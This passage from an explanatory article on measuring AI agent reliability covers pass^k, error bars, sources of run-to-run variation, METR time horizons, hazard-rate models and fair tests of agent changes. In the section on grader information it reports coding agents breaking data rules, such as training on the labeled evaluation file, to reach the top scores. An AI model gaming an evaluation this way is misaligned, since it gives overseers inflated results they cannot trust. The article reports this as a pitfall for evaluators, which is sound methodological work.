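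A perfect record can also mislead. If all ten runs succeed, the estimate of pass^8 is 100%, and the variance formula applied to the observed rate gives an error of zero. But an agent with a true success rate of 74% would pass ten runs in a row about one time in twenty, and its true pass^8 would be only 9%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure.

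### More tasks or more runs?

Estimating an agent's success rate on a single task to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 runs if the true rate is 80%. Most evaluators want the average over many tasks, which takes fewer runs per task, but they then have to decide how to divide the runs among the tasks.

With M tasks and n runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

(variance between tasks + variance within a task / n) / M.

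The variance between tasks comes from differences in difficulty, and the variance within a task comes from repeated runs turning out differently. More runs shrink only the second part, while more tasks shrink both. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) estimated the two for an agent using a Sonnet model on 87 tasks, and got 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. With those values, a budget of 500 runs gives these standard errors:

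| Division of 500 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 1.9 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 3.9 points |
| 50 tasks, 10 runs each | 5.4 points |

*Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves that when runs are the only cost and tasks differ in difficulty, it is best to run as many tasks as possible once each. In practice, writing and checking each task also costs money, and the best number of runs per task is then √[(cost of a task / cost of a run) × (variance within tasks / variance between tasks)].

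Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, applied the same formula to 16 models on 99 programming problems. Repeating problems became worthwhile once adding a new problem cost about as much as 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem were optimal when it cost about as much as 88. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bars by at most 23%, because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. But each run was a single answer at a low temperature, and agents can vary more. The spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found for one of their agents implies that about half of the variance in its results came from differences between runs of the same task, so repetition could narrow its error bars by nearly 30%.

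Running each task once is the right design only for estimating the average success rate. It cannot measure consistency, and calculating pass^k takes at least k runs of each task. A reasonable plan is to use every sound task available, run each two or three times as a pilot, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and then decide how many more runs are needed for the chosen k. If the goal is only a precise average on a fixed set of tasks, *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) suggests giving the remaining runs mainly to the tasks whose outcomes varied in the pilot.

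### Error bars over tasks

Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about how the agent handles other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3. The incorrect standard error also keeps shrinking as runs are added, even though there are still only 20 tasks.

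The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the per-task success rates (or pass^k values) divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Li and colleagues estimate the error with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all 20 runs of each task together, and records how much the average varies. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 succeeds in 66.5% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 65.4%, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6 points, so it is uncertain which model has the higher success rate.

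Many rankings are this fragile. Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard. *Terminal Bench Leaderboard Rankings Luck or Skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, resampled tasks in the same way and found a statistical tie between the top two agents on Terminal-Bench.

An evaluator who cares only about the exact tasks in the benchmark can ignore the variance between tasks, so more runs keep making the estimate more precise. Bjarnason and colleagues' advice on sample size applies to this narrower case. For an agent with typical variation, they calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Nine runs of SWE-bench Verified are 4,500 attempts per agent, and even that many would not show that the improvement carries over to repairs outside the benchmark.

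### Why identical runs differ

Sampling is the most familiar source of variation. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Once two runs differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts, and the difference can grow with every tool call. For one of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents, the typical pair of runs first differed at the fifth token.

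Runs still vary at a temperature of zero because of rounding errors. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total, and when two tokens are almost tied, that difference decides which one the model picks. The same agent's runs still diverged at this setting, but typically at the 56th token instead of the fifth.

Even at temperature zero, two runs of the same task can start identically and end with different results. In one example, the task was to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a web framework. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right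 place and passed.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make scores steadier in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests. One agent's standard deviation from run to run rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Another's stayed at 1.0, but its success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Evaluators should therefore probably test an agent at the settings its users will have, although some experiments deliberately remove randomness to isolate the effect of a change.

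Simulated customers add variation. In τ-bench, the agent ran at a temperature of zero but the model playing the customer ran at 1.0, so the customer's wording varied between runs. This is realistic, but it means that pass^k reflects variation in both the agent and the customer. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, gave simulated customers different personalities and reported pass rates of 50% and 100% on the same task, but the experiment had only 19 conversations, so the gap could easily be due to chance. In Claw-Eval's dialogue tasks, Ye and colleagues used one model at a temperature of 0.7 as both the customer and the judge, so some of the variation may come from the grading.

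The last source is the environment. Websites change, searches return new results and tools time out. Ye and colleagues made each call to a simulated service fail or stall with a set probability. As that probability rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three runs barely changed, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of three models, the gap between the two shares grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

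### Results since 2024

The GPT-4o figures above, from τ-bench in 2024, were among the first pass^k results. Agents have improved a great deal since, but Princeton's reliability dashboard still shows a substantial difference between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers.

Some of the most demanding recent figures come from Thinkingbox, where Li and colleagues ran each of the 507 tasks 20 times:

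| Model | Success rate | pass^20 | pass^20 ÷ success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

Since k equals n here, pass^20 is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all 20 runs. This is a very poor estimate for any one task, but a reasonable one when averaged over 507. Claude Opus 5 looks somewhat like agent A, with a large block of tasks that it solves reliably. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to agent B. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Its success rate is about three-quarters of Claude's, but its pass^20 is less than a quarter.

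Such differences also appear with only three runs. On the service and dialogue tasks of Claw-Eval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 82.9% of tasks at least once (pass@3), but Sonnet solved 67.8% of tasks all three times and Gemini 57.8%.

Better models may gain mainly in consistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose faults in software systems, running each three times. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but cut the share solved in only some runs from 32–36% to 7–8%. This fits poorly with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that newer models are not reliably more consistent. The result covers one pair of models on one kind of task, so it doesn't overturn that finding, but it suggests that the answer depends on the task. One agent using Luna scored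 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs, which shows how misleading a single run can be.

### What pass^k hides

A low pass^k can mean that an agent cannot do most of the tasks or that it does them inconsistently. An agent that always solves 10% of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^20 of 10%, almost the same as Qwen3.8-27B's. That agent needs the ability to solve more tasks, whereas Qwen3.8-27B needs to be more consistent on tasks it can already solve some of the time.

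Dividing pass^k by the success rate partly separates the two. The ratio is the probability that, given a randomly chosen successful run, k − 1 further runs of the same task would all succeed too. For k = 4, the ratio is 1 for agent A and 0.51 for agent B.

In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) apply this ratio, with k = 3, to a version of τ²-bench translated into five languages spoken in Southeast Asia. When they translated everything the agent saw, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest success rate of three models, 0.61, but the lowest ratio, 0.59. Qwen3-235B had the highest ratio, 0.63, although it was by far the weakest of the three on the original English tasks. The differences in the ratio are small, but they show that it can rank models differently from the success rate.

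The separation is only partial because the ratio still depends on ability. If an agent has the same success rate p on every task, its ratio is p to the power k − 1. At k = 4, an agent that succeeds half the time has a ratio of 0.125 and agent B has 0.51, though neither agent's success rate varies across tasks. The ratio also falls as k rises, so it is comparable only between agents tested with the same k. Anyone reporting the ratio should also give the success rate and k.

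Pass^k also depends on the pass mark. Claw-Eval scores each run between 0 and 1 and counts about 0.75 as a pass. With a mark of 0.75, an agent that scores 0.74, 0.78 and 0.79 on a task fails pass^3, while a less consistent agent that scores 0.76, 0.80 and 0.99 passes. Ye and colleagues found that moving the mark between 0.70 and 0.80 left the ranking of models largely the same (the rank correlation stayed at 0.89 or above). The pass^3 score itself is more sensitive to the mark, because a single run just below it fails the whole task. Thinkingbox has a stricter rule, under which a run passes only if it meets all of the task's checks. Figures from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even at the same k.

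When grading gives a score, the spread of scores is also worth reporting. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports it for a single coding task, running each pairing it compares 52 times and scoring the finished program on a continuous measure. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both reached a best score of 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task, but Qwen's other runs did not match it.

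## Measuring how success falls as tasks get longer

A common calculation predicts how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and needs every step to be right, it completes a task of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for 10 steps, 50% for 69 steps and 37% for 100. At 99.9% per step, the success rate would fall to half at 693 steps.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error. It also assumes that a step is no harder in a long task than in a short one.

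### Testing the assumptions

Using the average reliability per step causes little error by itself, even when some steps are riskier than others. If nine steps never fail and the tenth fails 10% of the time, the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and the average of 99% gives a prediction of 90.4%. Not knowing how many steps a task has is a bigger problem. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report in *Beyond pass@1* that document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25.

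The arithmetic can greatly underestimate success when errors are not independent. Suppose an agent misreads the request in one run out of twenty, gets 20% of the steps wrong in those runs, and makes no other errors. It gets 1% of all steps wrong, which would imply a 37% success rate on 100-step tasks if errors were independent, but it completes 95% of them.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found one reason why errors bunch together. They had models look up numbers and keep a running total, and edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors there were in a model's history, the more often its next answer was wrong. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it. This effect changes whether a run passes only when the agent could still have repaired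 the first mistake.

Recovering from errors can change the result even more. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises the task length at which it succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. How often an agent recovers depends partly on whether its tools reject wrong arguments, which only some tools did in the flight-change example.

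### METR's time horizon

Since steps are hard to count, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Experts attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

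A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. A 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

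The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts (tdo, 2025), puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solves most of METR's tasks and few of them are long enough to test its limits. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities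 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that taking failed human attempts into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the rate of progress is much better established than any one model's horizon.

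The difficulty added by a tenfold increase in human time also depends on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

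### The half-life hypothesis

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. This chance is called the hazard rate, written λ. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

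S(t) = e^(−λt).

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p gives a horizon of −ln(p)/λ. The ratio of two horizons does not depend on λ:

- 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32
- 99% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 1/69

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If horizons continued to double every seven months, as they had until then, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

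Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 was reasonably close to 0.32, and the exponential curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, because it halves the rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it, and so understates the discrepancy.)

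Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale and k lets the hazard change. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and that the decline is steeper for people.

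The choice of curve hardly affects the 50% horizon but greatly changes the 99% horizon. The last column below applies each ratio to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Curve | 80% ÷ 50% horizon | 99% ÷ 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, with a slope of 1 | 0.25 | 1/99 | 7 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/1,160 | 37 seconds |

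METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before looking at the data. He calls the 99% horizon deeply uncertain. METR does not report one, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A 99% horizon calculated from a published 50% horizon is therefore unreliable.

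### Why the curve cannot show how risk changes

A more basic problem with Ord's revised conclusion is that a horizon curve compares different tasks, not different moments within one task. Ord had noted in 2025 that a mix of easy and hard tasks could make the hazard seem to fall even if it was constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) works out the extent of this ambiguity.

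Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2 per hour.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 14% | 52% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 2% | 42% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 0% | 34% |

If all tasks were alike and the hazard were constant, a success rate of 52% at one hour would imply 27% at two hours. The actual average is 42% because some tasks are harder than others, even though the hazard is constant within each task. The agent has already failed most of the hard tasks at one hour, and another hour on the easy ones adds few failures. An analyst looking only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the hazard falls as the agent goes on.

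Zhao proves that differences in difficulty between tasks can lower the fitted Weibull shape parameter k but not raise it. If tasks vary in difficulty, a fit of 0.6 therefore shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6. The hazard could be falling, constant or rising, and a larger sample of single runs would not show which.

Repeated runs can help show whether the agent gets safer as a task goes on or the tasks simply differ in difficulty. The chance that two runs of a task both succeed is the square of its success rate, and squaring the success rate doubles the accumulated risk. If each task has a constant hazard, doubling its length also doubles the accumulated risk. So pass^2 at one hour should equal the ordinary success rate at two hours, whatever the mix of tasks. In the example, pass^2 at one hour is the average of 0.90² and 0.14², or 42%, which matches the two-hour success rate.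 If all the tasks had been equally hard and the agent had become safer, pass^2 would have been 0.52², or 27%.

Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results pointed to a rising hazard. Results from the newer release are less clear. Three of the five strong models that allowed the strictest comparison showed a rising hazard, but none of ten models did when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

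### The same steps inside a longer task

Even repeated runs don't test the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and an analyst needs it to treat a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues. METR's data contain each task at only one length and record only whether the agent completed it. If long tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length, and in these data that fall looks the same as one caused by a hazard that rises within each task.

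Zhao tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another list, and repeats this with the next entries. Each 24-step problem consists of the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem. In each of four experiments, the model attempted 100 new problems eight times at each length, and Zhao compared its success on the steps the two lengths share.

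| Experiment | Lengths | Drop in success on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pilot, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, replication, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, same replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, breakdown of causes | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

The prefix assumption failed every time. In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended at step 24, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In the replication at the recommended settings, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued.

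Longer lists in the prompt were the largest cause of the drop. For Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists while still asking for only 24 values lowered the score by 11.5 points, and asking for more values made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more values accounted for much of the rest. Some of that model's drop came from runs that gave no usable answer, but excluding those runs still left a drop of 27 points. Longer lists also led to longer reasoning, so the experiments do not show whether the model lost its place in the list or in its own reasoning.

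Failures also became more frequent later in the task. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about the level of the short problem. This suggests that splitting long jobs into shorter ones could help, although someone has to verify the value passed from each job to the next.

The experiments used two small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. An agent does get a longer input when it has more bookings to process, but Zhao did not test such an agent. The experiments weaken the case that the hazard rises in METR's data, but they don't strengthen the case that it falls.

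### Ten models on short and long tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested agents on more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of estimated human time. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. In the plain scaffold, which simply alternates reasoning and tool calls, success fell with length and then leveled off:

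| Human time | Mean success rate | MiniMax M2.5 | GLM-4.5 Air | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 93.9% | 89.9% | 47.5% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 81.8% | 78.8% | 22.2% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 34.3% |

GLM-4.5 Air was the best model on the shortest tasks but fell 16 points behind MiniMax M2.5 on the longest. Someone choosing a model for long tasks could easily pick the wrong one by testing only on short tasks.

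The kind of work mattered more than its length. With partial credit included, the average programming score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. The average for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, probably because some long documents need few tool calls.

In Khanal and colleagues' results, success mostly falls more slowly than a constant per-step success rate would predict, although they conclude that it falls faster. They assume that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones, and cite Qwen3 30B, which scored 22.2% on the longer tasks when its 75.8% on the shortest ones predicts 33.0% (0.758⁴). But eight of the ten models scored higher than the same calculation predicts. This doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because each range of task lengths contains different tasks and the averages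 mix easy and hard ones, as in Zhao's argument.

They also report that the strongest models' results varied more between long tasks than between short ones, and interpret this as a sign of capability. Most of the increase is probably due to the lower success rate on long tasks. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is near 50%, so a model that drops from 93% to 83% will show more than twice the variance even if nothing else about its behavior changes.

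One result does resemble Zhao's. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to errors that lead to more errors, but harder first subtasks in the long tasks would explain it just as well. The scaffold may also have contributed, since it stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens.

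### Chains of known length

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal (2026) controlled the number of steps directly, using synthetic tasks that a program could check exactly. The four kinds of task were updating account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, each of which revealed only the next one. Nine models produced 10,664 runs.

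| Success on the hidden chain | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who tested Qwen2.5-72B on chains of up to four links would have seen no failures. These models are now old and mostly small, so the exact chain length at which they collapsed is a poor guide to current agents. The figures are also rough. All are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per cell.

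Mittal reports that a constant error rate per step was the best of three simple descriptions of the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. It fits the hidden chain poorly. With a constant error rate, 87% success at eight links implies about 76% at sixteen, but Qwen2.5-72B achieved only 13%. The paper's projections for well-known benchmarks are also unreliable, because they combine a per-step reliability of 0.61 with a success rate of 42% over eight steps. A per-step reliability of 0.61 implies a success rate of only about 2% over eight steps (0.61⁸).

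Accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. But an early error in a balance carries forward and can make many later answers incorrect. Zhao's experiments are better evidence on whether the hazard rises because they count only the first error in each run.

The two also disagree about the cause. Mittal argues that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context, because trimming the conversation made success fall faster. But trimming also removed earlier work that the model may have needed. Zhao lengthened the input without asking for more steps and still saw a large drop. Zhao's comparison seems to isolate input length better, so length probably matters, at least for some tasks. Mittal's result still suggests that shortening the history indiscriminately can make agents less reliable.

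The evidence that the hazard falls during a task is weak because it comes from comparing different tasks. In the controlled arithmetic problems, errors became more likely as the problem went on. It is still unknown whether this is true of current agents on ordinary work. An operator will learn more by testing the actual task at several lengths than by choosing among the curves.

### Measuring an agent at several lengths

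1. Choose a task that can grow without changing its beginning. For an airline, this could be a group booking with a series of changes, where each change depends on the seats that the earlier ones left free. Make versions with 5, 10, 20 and 40 changes, so that each shorter version is the start of the longer ones. Forty unrelated bookings would be a poor choice, because the operator could simply give them to forty separate agents.
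2. Write at least 50 such bookings if the budget allows, and use every one at every length. Zhao used 100.
3. Fix checkpoints in advance, for example after changes 5, 10 and 20. Save the database at each checkpoint and grade it later, without telling the agent. Also record the first error and whether the agent repaired it.
4. Add a version that contains all 40 requests but asks the agent to carry out only the first 10. Comparing it with the ordinary 10-change version shows how much damage the longer input does by itself.
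5. Run each version several times from a fresh state, with the same model, scaffold and settings. Shuffle the order so that a slow server does not affect only the long runs. Make the limits on steps and tokens generous enough for the longest version, and count the runs that hit them separately.
6. Compare success on the first 10 changes between the 10-change and 40-change versions, booking by booking. A drop means that the longer task makes its own early steps harder, so the short test overstates how well the agent will start a long job.
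7. Within the 40-change runs, calculate the failure rate for changes 1–10, 11–20, 21–30 and 31–40, each time counting only runs that were correct up to that point. A rising rate may mean that the agent gets worse as it goes on. Check whether the later changes are simply harder by giving them to the agent as a separate task, starting from a correct database.
8. Report the success rate and pass^k at each length, with error bars calculated over bookings, not runs. If the job requires 99% success, find the longest version at which the agent demonstrably achieves it, and do not extrapolate from the length at which it succeeds half the time.

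## Testing whether a change made the agent more reliable

Suppose the airline adds an instruction telling its agent to reread the fare rules before every booking. Its developers test the old and new versions three times on each of 200 tasks, and the share of tasks that the agent completes all three times rises from 50% to 60%. The instruction may have caused the rise, but the rise could also be due to chance, or to the new version having had more attempts or tokens. Someone may also have written the instruction after reading the grader's answers, or it may help only on these 200 tasks.

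A fair test runs both versions on the same tasks, the same number of times, from fresh states, with the same model and limits. It also mixes the two versions' runs together, because the company hosting a model can change it from one week to the next, which makes a baseline score saved from last month a poor comparison. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which evaluates changes to small coding agents, runs the unchanged agent in the same job queue as every modified version.

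Developers should also choose the main comparison before they see the results. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of tool interfaces, the researchers fixed all seven main comparisons before they inspected the combined results. One comparison only had to show that the new interface was not much worse, with the tolerable loss set in advance at 0.10. That is the right approach for a change that is supposed to be harmless, because finding no significant difference may only mean that the test was too small to detect the harm.

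### Equal attempts and equal tokens

An agent that gets more attempts at a task will usually solve more tasks, even if the method being tested doesn't help. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, examined a popular method in which a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's scaffold after studying its failures. On a single attempt at Terminal-Bench 2.1, the original scaffold solved 67.6% of tasks, averaged over three models, and the rewritten scaffold solved 69.7%. Over five rounds of rewriting, the agents solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, which is 11 points more than the original scaffold solved in one attempt but less than the 82.0% it solved in five attempts without rewriting.

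On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of long video games, rewriting the scaffold did beat repeated attempts in a fixed scaffold, by 80% with equal budgets.

The baseline therefore needs as many attempts as the new method. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for its training method, which averages 2.10 runs per task. If nothing can pick out the best attempt, extra attempts don't help the baseline, and developers can instead give it a higher token limit or more time to reason.

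### No information from the grader

Wang and colleagues also found that the success rate rose by 14 points when the benchmark's tests picked the best of five attempts, but by 4 points, from 68.2% to 72.3%, when the model picked. A company without such tests should expect a gain closer to 4 points.

The grader's verdict can reach an agent indirectly. A scaffold may retry only the runs that failed, a memory system may keep only the runs that passed, or a developer may read the grading script and then improve the prompt.

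Agents can also exploit data they should not use. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the coding task was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of 312 runs broke the rules about data, for example by training on the labeled evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. It therefore makes sense to read the best runs first when checking a surprising gain.

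### A neutral interruption

A mid-run warning gives the agent advice, but it also makes the agent stop and look again. To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the interruption, researchers can interrupt a comparison group at the same moments with a message that contains no specific advice. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found that specific advice worked better than leaving the agent alone, but a message without it did not.

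Interruptions can also disrupt runs that were going well. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs, and a warning rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed but spoils 10% of those that would have succeeded. The success rate gains 6 points (0.2 × 0.3) and loses 8 (0.8 × 0.1), so it falls to 78%. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that the effect of the wording depends on the model. Removing the warning text but keeping the intervention helped Qwen-3-8B in one setup and hurt GLM-4.7, so developers who switch models should repeat this control.

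### A plain rerun

Rerunning the unchanged agent shows how many tasks change their result by chance. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the parts of web pages, an agent using GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% twice in a row on the same 278 tasks, yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. If its developer had changed the prompt between the runs, the change would have seemed to fix about 24 tasks and break about 24 others. Results can vary even at temperature zero. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, 113 of 980 tasks changed result between two identical runs at that setting.

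Whether a task counts as "fully reliable" can be even less stable. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task passes all three runs about 51% of the time. If the same agent repeats the three runs under the same conditions, the task's classification will change about half the time.

How often an unchanged agent's results flip between success and failure depends on the tasks, so developers have to measure it on their own tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the unchanged agent solved 10 of 128 tasks in all eight runs and 83 in none. It solved the other 35 in some runs but not others.

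A common mistake is to retest only the tasks that the old version failed. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each task fails about 40 out of 100. If its developer changes nothing and reruns those 40, about 24 will pass, which looks like an improvement. Rerunning all 100 avoids this error, because about 24 of the 60 tasks that passed the first time will now fail.

Detecting small differences also takes more runs than most papers use. *Identical Runs, Different Results* compared pairings of agent and model on the flight-delay task, and with three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that two runs of the whole benchmark per version are typically enough to detect a 5-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

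### Held-out tasks

A developer who studies an agent's failures, changes the prompt and retests it on the same tasks may only have fitted the prompt to those tasks. To check for this, the developer can set some tasks aside at the start and test on them only once, after the change is final. When Wang and colleagues did this with the rewritten scaffolds, little of the improvement carried over to the held-out tasks, even though they came from the same benchmark.

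Tasks from a later period are a harder test. The programs in *Identical Runs, Different Results* kept only a third of their improvement on flights from the following year. An airline could likewise reserve next month's requests for testing.

### Comparing the versions task by task

Scores usually vary far more between tasks than between agents. In *UserSWE* (2026), a 72-task benchmark of coding agents in conversation with users, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.283 between tasks and 0.073 between agents. If two agents worked on different sets of 72 tasks, differences in task difficulty alone would give the difference between their average scores a standard error of nearly 0.05. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results on each one removes that source of error.

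McNemar's test does this for results with two categories. Here are the airline's 200 tasks, where "reliable" means that all three runs succeeded:

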